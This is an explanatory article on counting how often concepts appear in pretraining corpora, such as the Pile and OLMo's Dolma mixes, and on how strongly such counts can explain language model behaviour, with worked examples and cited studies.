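# Estimating how often a concept appears in pretraining data to explain model behaviour

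## What a frequency explanation says

A frequency explanation attributes a language model's behaviour to how often the relevant concept appeared in its training data. For example, suppose a model correctly says that the poet Dante was born in Florence. When asked where a minor poet of the same century was born, it names a town where he never lived. A frequency explanation would be that Dante's birthplace appeared in the training data more often than the other poet's.

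Researchers offer explanations of this kind for what models know, for what they make up and for some of what they refuse. Often the explanation is right, or partly right. But the onlooker's remark compresses a statement with four parts, and nobody can judge it until someone has spelled them out:

- A corpus: the body of text in which somebody did the counting. It may or may not be the text the model trained on.
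- A unit: the thing counted. This could be the word "Dante", the pair "Dante" and "Florence", or only those sentences that state where he was born.
- A behaviour: the thing measured in the model, such as the share of birthplaces it gets right over a thousand poets.
- A link: the claim that connects the number to the behaviour, which can run anywhere from "these go together" to "this caused that".

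Published work also leaves out parts of the explanation. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how often models make up facts, gives the usual reasoning that models are more likely to recall well-known entities because these are more likely to appear in training data. It then estimates how well known an entity is from page views, links and page length, without counting anything in a training text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that the model LLaMA-3-8B recalled the fact correctly in 5% of cases for subjects with little-viewed Wikipedia pages and in 52% for those with the most-viewed pages. That gap is large, but page views measure how much people read about a subject rather than how often it appears in the text the model learned from.

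The choice of behaviour matters as much. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured as the number of statements about each in the Wikidata database, and tested both recall (how much of the truth a model produces) and precision (how much of what it produces is true). From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures.

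The link between frequency and accuracy can even reverse. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked only at facts that models already answered correctly, then trained the models on altered versions of related facts. After this training, all four models were more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer was a popular entity.

### How text becomes a model

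Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The developer feeds the model text, called the pretraining corpus. The model predicts what comes next in the text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions.

Models read this text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common name may be a single token, while an unusual surname may take four or five. Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens, and current models are trained on trillions of them.

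A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page, a scientific PDF or a file of code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can download. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, cut these to 38.8 billion by filtering out spam, non-English pages and other unwanted text, and had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which already included instructions and worked reasoning.

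Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Usually the developer first trains it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The order and number of stages vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed several open models through these stages and concluded that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

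A count in the pretraining corpus covers only the text used to train the base model, but most people test the post-trained model. A refusal or an "I don't know" may come from post-training, which the count leaves out.

### Counting in a three-document corpus

Suppose the whole corpus consists of these documents:

- Document A: "Dante was born in Florence. Dante wrote in Tuscan, and Dante died in exile."
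- Document B: "Dante died in Ravenna, where his tomb still stands, though Florence has asked for his bones."
- Document C: "Florence lies on the Arno. Trains from Rome reach Florence in ninety minutes, and Florence fills up in June."

The occurrence count is the number of places where a string appears, which is 4 for "Dante" and 5 for "Florence". The document frequency is the number of documents that contain the string, or the concept, at least once, which is 2 for Dante and 3 for Florence. Words with similar occurrence counts can have very different document frequencies. In one collection of Reuters news stories, "try" occurs 10,422 times and "insurance" 10,440 times, but "try" appears in 8,760 stories and "insurance" in only 3,997.

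A co-occurrence count is the number of documents, or of stretches of fixed length, that contain two concepts together. Dante and Florence appear together in two documents, A and B, but B would not help a model learn where Dante was born. If the documents are split into consecutive stretches of five words, only one stretch contains both names, and it states his birthplace. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted shared documents for thousands of quiz questions, with Dante and Florence as their worked example.

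All these counts are estimates of exposure, the number of times the concept came up during training. Exposure can differ from every one of them because developers don't use every document in a corpus equally often. Ettinger and colleagues scored web pages for quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. If the toy corpus were treated the same way, with document A used seven times, B once and C never, the counts would change a good deal.

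| Measure | Dante | Florence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence count | 4 | 5 | |
| Document frequency | 2 | 3 | |
| Co-occurrence count, by document | | | 2 |
| Co-occurrence count, by five-word stretch | | | 1 |
| Exposure (A seven times, B once, C never) | 22 | 8 | 8 documents read |

Florence is the more frequent name in the corpus. In training, Dante is, by almost three to one.

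Exposure also grows as training goes on, so Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions up to each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. "Exposure" has other meanings in the field, for instance in research on detecting whether a particular text was in the training set. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, use it only for frequency in the training data, which is the sense used here.

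### Why analysts use logarithms and ranks

Word counts are extremely uneven. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, gives the rough shape. Rank the words of a text from most to least frequent; then, as Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf’s law*, puts it,

frequency of a word = C / rank of the word,

where C is a constant that depends on the text. The second word should occur half as often as the first, the third a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times. The law predicts about 34,986 for the second word and 23,324 for the third, and the real figures are 36,411 for "of" and 28,852 for "and".

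Zipf's law fits second place closely and third place rather loosely, which is typical. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted a little over 40% of them. The law describes the general shape of a frequency distribution well, but it is a poor way to estimate a missing count.

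Names follow much the same pattern. If mentions of a thousand poets followed the law exactly and the most famous had 10,000, the tenth would have 1,000, the hundredth 100 and the last 10. The ten most famous would account for 39% of all mentions, and the 500 least famous for 9%. The average would be about 75, but only 133 poets would reach it. The many rarely mentioned poets are the long tail. Rarity here is relative. In the corpus that Chan and colleagues searched, China has 441 million mentions and Luxembourg 6.8 million, so Luxembourg is far down the list of countries, even though it has more mentions than any poet is likely to get.

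If the thousand poets are plotted by number of mentions on an ordinary scale, a handful spread across the page and the rest pile up at the left edge. A logarithmic scale fixes this by giving each tenfold increase the same distance. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1, of 1,000 is 3, and of 10,000 is 4. Logarithms also make sense because going from 10 mentions to 100 probably helps a model more than going from 10,000 to 10,090. Zero has no logarithm, so some analysts add one to every count. Kandpal and colleagues instead discarded questions with a count of zero, because they thought these mostly came from errors in their software.

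Using ranks goes further and keeps only the order of the counts. An analyst who undercounts every poet by half still gets the ranks right.

Two statistics recur throughout this literature. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It ranges from −1, when the orders are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are the same. At 0 the rankings show no tendency to rise together, and at 0.5 they tend to agree but many items are out of place. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a score ranks a random item of one class, such as a question the model got right, above a random item of the other. An AUC of 1 means it always does, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 0 means the order is always reversed.

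Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested whether people find metaphors with rarer words more novel. They measured rarity using the logarithm of each word's count in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Against human novelty ratings of 15,155 metaphors, rarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 and an AUC of 0.90. The two figures are not interchangeable. The AUC is an easier test because it measures only how well rarity ranks the 353 most novel metaphors above the rest, regardless of how the rest are ordered.

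A correlation also depends on which items go into it. Mozafari and colleagues compared exposure with Wikipedia page views for 2,000 entities and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.755. However, for each type of entity, they had selected only the 200 with the most exposure and the 200 with the least from a larger sample. The correlation was 0.41 within the high-exposure group and 0.10 within the low-exposure group. Much of the 0.755 therefore comes from the gap between the two groups, and an analyst could learn very little from it about which of two obscure poets had more exposure.

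### Three strengths of claim

The weakest useful claim is that counts predict behaviour. Chan and colleagues asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but the corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Early in training, models tended to pick the name that appeared more often. Someone who knew only the counts could have guessed many of the models' answers. That is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which answers a person should check.

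A stronger claim is that counts explain the behaviour better than rival factors do, which requires naming and measuring those rivals. Chan and colleagues fitted a statistical model with three factors: the ratio of mentions, the order of the two names in the question, and the ratio of the true values. They removed each factor in turn to see how much worse the predictions became. At the earliest public checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 32B, the ratio of mentions mattered most in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

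Large countries also get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that favours familiar names will often appear to know geography. Asking for the smaller of the two countries separates these possibilities, because the familiar name is then usually wrong. Mentions still mattered most in eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller country. That is good evidence against the rival explanations on the list, though it can't rule out others.

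The strongest claim is that changing the count would change the behaviour. Correlation can't establish this; testing it requires altering the training data and training again. Chan and colleagues did so with small models of 163 million parameters. When they evened out how often countries appeared, the early preference for frequent names weakened. They say they have no such evidence for large models.

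Authors often shift between these claims through the choice of a single verb. Mozafari and colleagues use "explains" in their title, but their evidence shows strong prediction. When the larger of their two models judged which entities were more popular, its ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with exposure. To show that exposure explains the judgments better than real-world fame does, they would also need the correlation between the judgments and page views, but their results table includes only correlations with exposure.

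Fame is the standard example of a confounder, something that affects both frequency and behaviour and so can make one look like the cause of the other. Dante's fame leads people to write about him more, which raises his count. This would not be a problem if fame affected the model's answers only through the count, but it probably affects them in other ways too. Famous people have encyclopedia articles that give a birthplace in the opening line, so their mentions are more informative as well as more numerous. They also appear more often in the questions and answers that developers write for post-training. And famous poets may well come disproportionately from famous cities, in which case a model that guesses "Florence" for every medieval Italian will do better on the famous ones without having learned any birthplaces. An analyst who knows only that counts and correct answers rise together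 can't tell how much of the rise comes from the count and how much from these other effects.

Frequency can itself be the confounder. Earlier studies found that people rate a metaphor as more novel when a language model gives the word a low probability in its context (high surprisal). Momen and Zarrieß tracked this relationship through the training of the smallest Pythia model. The match between surprisal and novelty peaked at 0.62 after only 128 training steps, when surprisal had a correlation of 0.95 with word rarity. With further training, the match with novelty fell to about 0.45 and the correlation with rarity to about 0.60, while the link between rarity and novelty barely changed.

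## Choosing which corpus to count in

Before counting, an analyst has to find out whether the text they plan to search is the text the model was trained on. For most models, nobody outside the company can check this. Many developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run it, but they don't publish the training text. Direct counts are possible for the small group of models released with both.

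### Models with a public corpus

The oldest pair of models and corpus still in wide use is Pythia and the Pile. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built the Pile from 22 sources of mostly English text, including web pages, books, court opinions and patents. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia models of eight sizes on it, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and another eight on a version without near-duplicates. The Allen Institute has released three generations of OLMo models, each with a new corpus. Together Computer built RedPajama to imitate the private data behind Meta's LLaMA, and trained the RedPajama-INCITE models on it.

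The Dolma 3 sizes below come from Ettinger and colleagues. The other sizes come from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, which documents a free service for counting strings in public corpora.

| Models | Corpus | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The Pile | 211 million | 383 billion |
| OLMo | Dolma (version 1.7) | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo-mix-1124 | 3.08 billion | 4.58 trillion |
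| OLMo 3 | Dolma 3 Mix | 3.87 billion | 5.93 trillion |
| RedPajama-INCITE | RedPajama | 931 million | 1.39 trillion |

Token totals depend on the software that splits the text. The Pile has 383 billion tokens in infini-gram's count and 334 billion in Pythia's. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, split it roughly into ordinary words and got 286 billion. A 15% gap between two published totals may therefore come only from how the text was split.

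Several newer families also publish their data. Ettinger and colleagues count Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open alongside their own models. The European Open Source AI Index, last updated on 27 August 2026, lists Apertus, K2-V2, SmolLM3 and YuLan-Mini as well as OLMo 3 and Pythia. It also lists Llama and Qwen, so an analyst should check its separate entry for base-model data rather than assume that a listed model's data is public. Even when pretraining data is public, data from later training stages may not be. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *OLMo-Detect* that only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 give complete access to pretraining, midtraining and post-training data.

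### When the index leaves out part of training

The public index of OLMo-mix-1124 covers OLMo 2's pretraining but not the short midtraining stage that follows, so its counts are too low. Partly for this reason, Nik Khah treated every OLMo 2 count as a minimum when using the index to count sentences from novels in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026).

The missing text favours some sources over others. According to Shi and colleagues, OLMo 2's midtraining reuses Wikipedia, academic papers and the better web pages, and adds instructions, curated maths and questions from Stack Exchange. A count that omits this text probably misses more mentions of a poet with a Wikipedia article than of one whom people discuss only on obscure forums.

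Searching only OLMo 3's pretraining mix could miss more Wikipedia-derived text than it covers. That mix contains 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, but midtraining adds 3.0 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages. These are in the same form as most tests of factual knowledge.

Searching an index for a distinctive phrase from the published midtraining data is a quick way to check whether it includes midtraining. If the count is zero, the index probably leaves that stage out. Infini-gram has some fuller indexes named after the finished OLMo 2 assistants, and the one for the 32-billion-parameter model is about 35 billion tokens larger than the index of OLMo-mix-1124. Mozafari and colleagues indexed all three stages of OLMo 3's base training data, which total 27 terabytes.

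Even a complete index of the training data can't give an exact exposure count for every model. Mozafari and colleagues used one index for two sizes of OLMo 3, but the last stage of base training was 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. The larger model also went through midtraining as two parallel runs, which were then merged. If a name appeared once, in only one of the runs, it isn't obvious whether to count that as one exposure for the merged model, half an exposure or some other amount.

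Leaving out post-training data also makes counts too low. This data contains relatively little text, but it can matter for an entity with only a dozen mentions elsewhere. It can also differ between sizes of the same model, and Shi and colleagues had to build separate samples of the example answers and preference pairs for each size of OLMo 2. The simplest way to check for the influence of post-training is to give the base model the same test. If a behaviour appears only after post-training, pretraining counts are unlikely to explain it on their own. The check is less conclusive for OLMo 3 because its base model was trained on 6.1 billion tokens of instruction examples during midtraining.

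### When the model reads some sources more than once

One full pass over the Pile includes English Wikipedia three times, a collection of e-books called Books3 one and a half times, and general web pages once. All the repeats together increase the amount of text from 825 to 1,254 gibibytes.

Suppose an analyst counts two poets in the original sources, before any repetition:

| | Wikipedia (3 times) | Books3 (1.5 times) | Web pages (once) | Raw count | Exposure in one pass |
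|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poet A | 40 | 20 | 50 | 110 | 200 |
| Poet B | 10 | 10 | 110 | 130 | 155 |

Poet B has 18% more mentions in the raw text. In training, poet A has 29% more.

The Pythia models were trained on only 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens in that pass, so the expected exposures fall to about 180 and 139. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count with the tools that reproduce the exact training data, because these exclude text the models weren't trained on.

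The other eight Pythia models also trained on 300 billion tokens, but they used the deduplicated Pile, which has only 207 billion, so they made about one and a half passes over it. Without the deliberate repeats, poet A gets about 159 exposures and poet B about 188, assuming deduplication removed no mentions of either. So poet A is the more frequent name for half of the Pythia models and poet B for the other half.

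The multipliers are needed only if the index leaves out the repeated copies, and the Pile's index includes them. The *API Endpoint* page for infini-gram mini, a related search service, lists the Pile's training text as 1.31 trillion bytes, or 1,218 gibibytes, which is close to the size with repeats. Elazar and colleagues also found that more than 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates, which they attribute to this oversampling. A search of the Pile would therefore already return about 200 for poet A, and an analyst who multiplied by three again would count each Wikipedia mention nine times.

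OLMo 3 has two public versions of its pretraining data, and it's easy to search the wrong one. The pool is all the cleaned text the team had, and the mix is what they drew from it for training. Dividing tokens in the mix by tokens in the pool gives the average number of times the team used each source: 3.0 for code, 4.5 for mathematical web pages, 0.7 for Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 0.55 for general web pages. Counts in the pool are therefore too low for a programming library and too high for most subjects discussed on ordinary websites. Individual web pages vary widely around the 0.55 average because the team favoured higher-quality pages.

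### Deduplication and cutting

A search of a raw web crawl usually gives counts that are too high, because developers delete copies before training. When Ettinger and colleagues did this for OLMo 3, 67% of the filtered web documents were exact copies, and 23% of those left were near-copies. They then cut long repeated passages from the remaining documents, which removed another 14% of the text.

Removing duplicates can change how entities rank, because they may not all lose the same share of their mentions. A news agency story that a thousand sites reprinted may shrink to a handful of copies, while a thousand separate blog posts stay as they are. If the model trained on deduplicated text and the analyst searches the raw version, the analyst will overcount entities in widely reprinted stories. If the model trained on the duplicates and the analyst searches a cleaned version, the analyst will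 undercount them. To catch either error, the analyst can read twenty or thirty of the matching documents. If many are the same article, the count depends heavily on how the developer treated copies.

Cutting documents into training sequences matters mainly for counting co-occurrence. Pythia reads text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and an average document in Books3 runs to roughly 160,000 tokens, or nearly 80 sequences. If a book mentions Dante only in its first chapter and Florence only in its last, a document count records a co-occurrence even though the two names never appear in the same sequence. Document counts therefore overstate co-occurrence, and books cause most of the excess. An average web page in the Pile, at about 1,300 tokens, fits into a single sequence. The extreme case is an encyclopedia of the social sciences that Elazar and colleagues found stored as a single document of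 28 million tokens, in which almost any two ideas in the field will co-occur.

To see how much this matters, the analyst can recount only the pairs that fall within one sequence's length of each other. A large drop means that many of the original pairs were far apart in long documents. Counts of single names hardly change. When a document is repeated in training, it may be split at different points each time. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that the deduplicated Pythia models were trained on the same documents in their second pass, but that these were not necessarily divided into the same sequences.

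### Borrowing a corpus

When the training data are secret, an analyst can count in another corpus and hope that the proportions are similar, as they are for some purposes. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in five corpora: the Pile, C4, OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the English part of ROOTS. The Spearman correlation between the counts was between 0.87 and 0.97 for every pair of corpora. Counts from OpenWebText put the questions in nearly the same order as counts from the Pile (0.96), although OpenWebText is only about a twentieth of the size. The four lowest correlations all involve Wikipedia, the least varied of the five.

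Nik Khah made a similar comparison for 747 sentences from the middle of six novels, counting exact matches in OLMo-mix-1124 and the Pile. The correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.15. A sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-mix and ten times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in OLMo-mix and fourteen times in the Pile.

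These results are compatible, partly because the two studies counted different things. A document that mentions Dante and Florence counts regardless of its wording. Thousands of people write such documents independently, so different samples of the web contain them in similar proportions. A sentence from the middle of a novel mostly appears in copies of the whole book, so its count is close to the number of copies in the corpus, though a single curly quotation mark is enough to break a match. That number depends on a few decisions by the corpus's builders, such as whether to include a library of e-books and how often to repeat it. The Pile, for example, includes its Project Gutenberg books two and a half times. Most of the disagreement Nik Khah found was between one book and another, so the 747 sentences are effectively closer to six independent observations.

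The range of the counts also matters. Many TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so if a question's counts in two corpora differ by a factor of three, its rank barely changes. The novel sentences mostly have tens of copies, so the same difference can move one from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Treat the logarithm of each count as a part that both corpora share plus an independent error in each. Then

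correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + error variance).

For the novel sentences, the ratio between the two counts varied 27-fold from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the errors follow a bell curve, each count is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If counts for the trivia questions had errors of the same size, and the middle 80% of those counts ranged from 100 to 100,000 documents, the expected correlation would be 0.88. So the wider range alone could account for most of the difference between 0.15 and the trivia results, even if fact counts were no more reliable than sentence counts.

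Famous lines fall in between. Across twelve of them, including the openings of well-known novels, the ratio between the corpora varied only sixfold. People quote these lines in many places outside the books themselves, so their counts are more like those for facts.

The five corpora also agree closely on facts because they share a lot of text. C4 and part of the Pile both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the Pile also contains Wikipedia and an extended version of OpenWebText. This overlap mostly helps researchers who use a public corpus in place of a secret one, since the secret corpus probably includes much of the same material. But it also means that agreement between two public corpora can be weak evidence. For example, the web collection DCLM-baseline makes up about 95% of OLMo-mix-1124, so the two will agree on nearly everything because they are mostly the same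 text.

A borrowed corpus is therefore reasonable for ranking facts or well-known entities whose counts differ by a factor of a hundred or more. It is unreliable for estimating how often an exact wording appears, or which of two poets with a few dozen mentions each had more. Analysts can test whether a borrowed corpus suits their case by counting the same items in two corpora that share little text, then checking the correlation separately for the rare items.

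The absolute counts are less reliable than the ranks. Kandpal and colleagues had no access to GPT-3's training data, so they counted in OpenWebText and scaled the results up to the size of GPT-3's corpus. Scaling every count by the same factor doesn't change the order of the questions, but a specific count, such as 5,000 documents for a given fact, is then a guess. They put these results in an appendix with a warning.

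A substitute corpus can also be unsuitable because of its dates. The Pile dates from the end of 2020, so someone who became famous in 2023 will hardly appear in it. Dolma 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023. For recent names, infini-gram mini offers a Common Crawl collection from January 2025, which has the usual problem of duplicates.

### Counting up to a checkpoint

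A count over the whole corpus is wrong for any checkpoint before the last, because it includes text the model had not yet been trained on. Chan and colleagues therefore counted only the text used in training up to each checkpoint.

If the developer shuffled the data well, scaling down the total gives a good estimate for a common concept such as France, so a model halfway through training has had about half the exposures. Scaling fails for poet A, who has about 180 expected exposures over Pythia's 143,000 training steps. At step 1,000 the expected number is 1.3, and there is a 28% chance that the name hasn't appeared at all. Scaling also fails if the data mix changes during training, as it does when midtraining begins.

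These errors matter because frequency has the most influence early in training, when scaled totals are least reliable. OLMo 2's first public checkpoint was too late to show this stage, so Chan and colleagues reran the first 1,000 steps of the smallest model. Within 200 steps, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers on most of their comparison tasks.

To compute cumulative counts, an analyst needs to know the order of the training data and count it batch by batch. Pythia suits this well because it has a published data order and 154 checkpoints for each model. However, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints might not match the published order.

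## Turning a concept into something that can be counted

The same concept can appear in a corpus as many different strings. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) illustrates this with an excerpt from the Wikipedia article on Josh Allen, who plays American football for the Buffalo Bills. The excerpt refers to the team six times: once as "Buffalo Bills", twice as "the Bills", and once each as "Buffalo", "the team" and "their". It also uses "Buffalo" twice for the city in New York.

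A search for "Buffalo Bills" finds one of the six mentions. Adding "the Bills" and "Buffalo" finds three more, but also picks up both references to the city. The table lists the main ways to do better, roughly from least to most effort, although soft matching is quick once an index exists.

| Method | Misses | Wrongly includes | Suffices when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact string | Other names and spellings, pronouns | Other things with the same name | The name is distinctive and writers rarely vary it |
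| List of aliases | Unlisted names, pronouns | Other meanings of the aliases | None of the common aliases is ambiguous |
| Entity linking | Pronouns, entities outside the knowledge base | Names that the software links to the wrong entry | Names are ambiguous and the corpus is small |
| Coreference resolution | Phrases that the software can't tie to a name | Phrases that it ties to the wrong name | The analyst needs every mention |
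| Pair of entities | Statements that name only one of the two | Text that mentions both for another reason | The two rarely appear together for any other reason |
| Classifier | Documents unlike its examples or instructions | Many documents, if the concept is rare | The concept is common but has no fixed name |
| Soft matching | Names that don't correspond word for word | Phrases with similar words but another meaning | The wording varies only slightly |

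### Capitals, spaces and tokens

A search for an exact string can miss some of its occurrences. infini-gram splits a query into tokens and finds only places where the corpus has the same tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter. But a token often includes the space before a word, and capitals also change the tokens. "Buffalo" in mid-sentence, "Buffalo" straight after a quotation mark and "BUFFALO" in a headline may have different tokens, so a search for one can miss the other two.

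Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, counted how often diseases and symptoms appear near each other in two public corpora. They searched for each term as written, in lower case, and with an initial capital, each with and without a leading space. After they removed duplicate versions, most terms had four.

Ignoring case is simpler and finds matches in headlines and careless typing. However, it mixes up "Bills" with "bills" and "US" with "us", so case-sensitive search is usually better for a name that is also an ordinary word.

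### Lists of aliases

Wikidata lists alternative names for many entities, and Wikipedia redirects send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the page for *The New York Times*. Both sources need cleaning. For example, a book's title may redirect to its author, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) used only 33 types of redirect that clearly mark another form of a name.

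Wikidata also gives "us" as an alias of the United States. To remove such cases, Mozafari and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to keep only aliases that refer exclusively to the entity. A filter this strict would drop "Buffalo" for the football team, and perhaps "the Bills" too. It therefore lowers the counts of teams more than the counts of people with unusual names.

A longer list of synonyms doesn't always help. Jia and colleagues ranked possible diagnoses by how often each appeared near the patient's symptoms. In one case, "throbbing headache" never appeared near the correct diagnosis, hypertensive emergency. Adding "pounding headache" and two similar phrases moved that diagnosis from fourth place to first. In another case, they added "high blood pressure" and two other synonyms to "hypertension". The correct diagnosis, Dejerine syndrome, still had no matches, while other diagnoses gained some.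 The missing synonym may have been for the disease rather than the symptom, since Dejerine syndrome is also called medial medullary syndrome.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same mention twice. In the Josh Allen excerpt, "Buffalo Bills" has one match, "the Bills" two and "Buffalo" four. These add up to seven, but they cover only six places, because "Buffalo" also matches inside "Buffalo Bills". An OR-query avoids this by asking for places, or documents, that match at least one of the aliases and counting each once. For documents, an analyst can get the same result from separate searches:

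documents with A or B = documents with A + documents with B − documents with both.

If 800 documents contain "Buffalo Bills", 700 contain "the Bills" and 500 contain both, then 1,000 contain at least one.

When one alias contains another, a tool may count the same place twice. Mozafari and colleagues report that infini-gram prevents double counting, but its documentation gives no rule for this case. One can check this by searching for "Buffalo Bills OR Buffalo", which should return the same count as "Buffalo" alone. A higher count means the tool is counting some places twice. Variants in capitals and spacing don't have this problem, since each place in the corpus has only one set of tokens. Jia and colleagues could therefore add the counts for such variants when a list was too long for infini-gram, which accepts at most four terms in an OR-query.

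Adding up the counts for a concept's aliases assumes that a model connects them, but models do so only partly. Nishida and colleagues asked the same factual questions under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave "actor" for his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of this model, 23.7% of such pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Across 13 models, small changes in spelling mattered least, and initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

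They also found that accuracy was related to both the frequency of the name in the question and the total frequency of the entity, and that the total often added information beyond the name's count. An analyst should therefore keep both numbers. The entity's total is the better estimate of exposure, but the name's count may explain why a model fails when a question uses an unusual name.

### How LMEnt separates a team from a city

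LMEnt consists of a copy of English Wikipedia, in which software has marked every mention of an entity it could identify, and 12 small models trained on that text. Each entity has a Wikidata identifier, such as Q221626 for the Buffalo Bills and Q40435 for the city of Buffalo. Gottesman and colleagues combined three sources to decide which identifier belongs to each mention.

**Hyperlinks** are the most reliable source of mentions. A Wikipedia editor has linked the words "Buffalo Bills" to the team's page, so this mention gets a score of 1 for Q221626. But editors usually link only the first mention in an article, and hyperlinks account for 115 million of LMEnt's 400 million mentions.

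**Entity linking** finds more of the names. A program called ReFinED compares the text around each name with short descriptions of the entities it might refer to, then links the name to one of them with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later in the Josh Allen article, it links "Buffalo" to the city with a score of 0.98.

**Coreference resolution** finds phrases that refer to the same thing. A program called Maverick groups "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills", "the team", "their" and "Buffalo" where it means the team. The group has no identifier, so LMEnt uses two scores to assign it one from the members that hyperlinks or entity linking have already identified.

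One score compares spelling. For two phrases,

similarity = 2 × length of the longest run of characters they share / total length of both.

"Buffalo" has 7 characters and "Buffalo Bills" has 13, so their similarity is 14/20, or 0.70. LMEnt multiplies this by the score of the mention it already identified, which is 1 here. Spelling doesn't help with "the team", which shares only one character with "Buffalo Bills" and gets about 0.10.

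The other score uses the whole group. LMEnt adds up the support for each entity across the group's members, then converts the totals into shares:

share of entity A = e^(support for A) / sum of e^(support) over all entities in the group.

If one entity had a total of 3 and another had 1, their shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. Here only the Bills have any support, so every member of the group, including "the team" and "Buffalo", gets a score of 1 for the football team.

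In their tests, Gottesman and colleagues accepted a mention if it had a hyperlink or if one of its other scores was at least 0.6. The "Buffalo" in Allen's "Buffalo tenure" then counts towards the team, and the later "Buffalo" towards the city. They did this on whole articles before splitting them into the chunks given to the models, so a bare "Allen" in the second chunk can be identified from the full name in the first.

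The method takes a lot of computation. Entity linking and coreference resolution took five days on eight H100 processors for 3.6 billion tokens. At that speed, the same machines would need more than 22 years for OLMo 3's pretraining mix. With a corpus of that size, an analyst could still run the software on a sample, or on passages that a faster search has already found.

### How much better it works than string search

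Gottesman and colleagues compared LMEnt with several kinds of string search on 1,000 entities. For each entity, they took up to 100 chunks found by each method and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each chunk really mentioned the entity. LMEnt found more correct chunks for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the kind of string search.

LMEnt's precision, the share of its retrieved chunks that were correct, stayed above 97% however many chunks it retrieved. Precision fell to 84% for case-sensitive search on an entity's main name, and to 27% for case-insensitive search that included aliases, because some aliases also refer to other entities. Buffalo's aliases, for example, include "City of Light", which usually means Paris, and "The Queen City", which Cincinnati also uses.

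For entities with many matches, these results reflect precision more than how many mentions each method missed. When two methods both find more than 100 chunks, the one whose sample has fewer false matches scores higher. String search did sometimes miss nearly everything, finding fewer than ten matches for some frequent entities. The test also gives coreference resolution little chance to help, because the instructions to Gemini required a name or a standard part of one. Removing coreference resolution barely changed the results, but it may still have found many real mentions that the test didn't count.

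The method should also work outside Wikipedia, though probably less well, because most web pages have no hyperlinks to an encyclopedia. In LMEnt, however, a version with only entity linking had a win rate of 29.3%, close to the 33.3% for a version with only hyperlinks.

### Whether to count pronouns

Gottesman and colleagues also examined whether models learn facts better when the text names the entities explicitly. They tested a one-billion-parameter model on questions about pairs of entities, then looked at the parts of training where both entities appeared. "Donald Trump" counted as an explicit mention, and "the 47th president" and "he" as implicit ones.

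For pairs that appeared together in 10 to 1,000 chunks, explicit mentions were slightly more common when the model answered correctly. The difference was larger above 1,000 chunks and absent below 10, where the text named both entities explicitly whether or not the model learned the fact.

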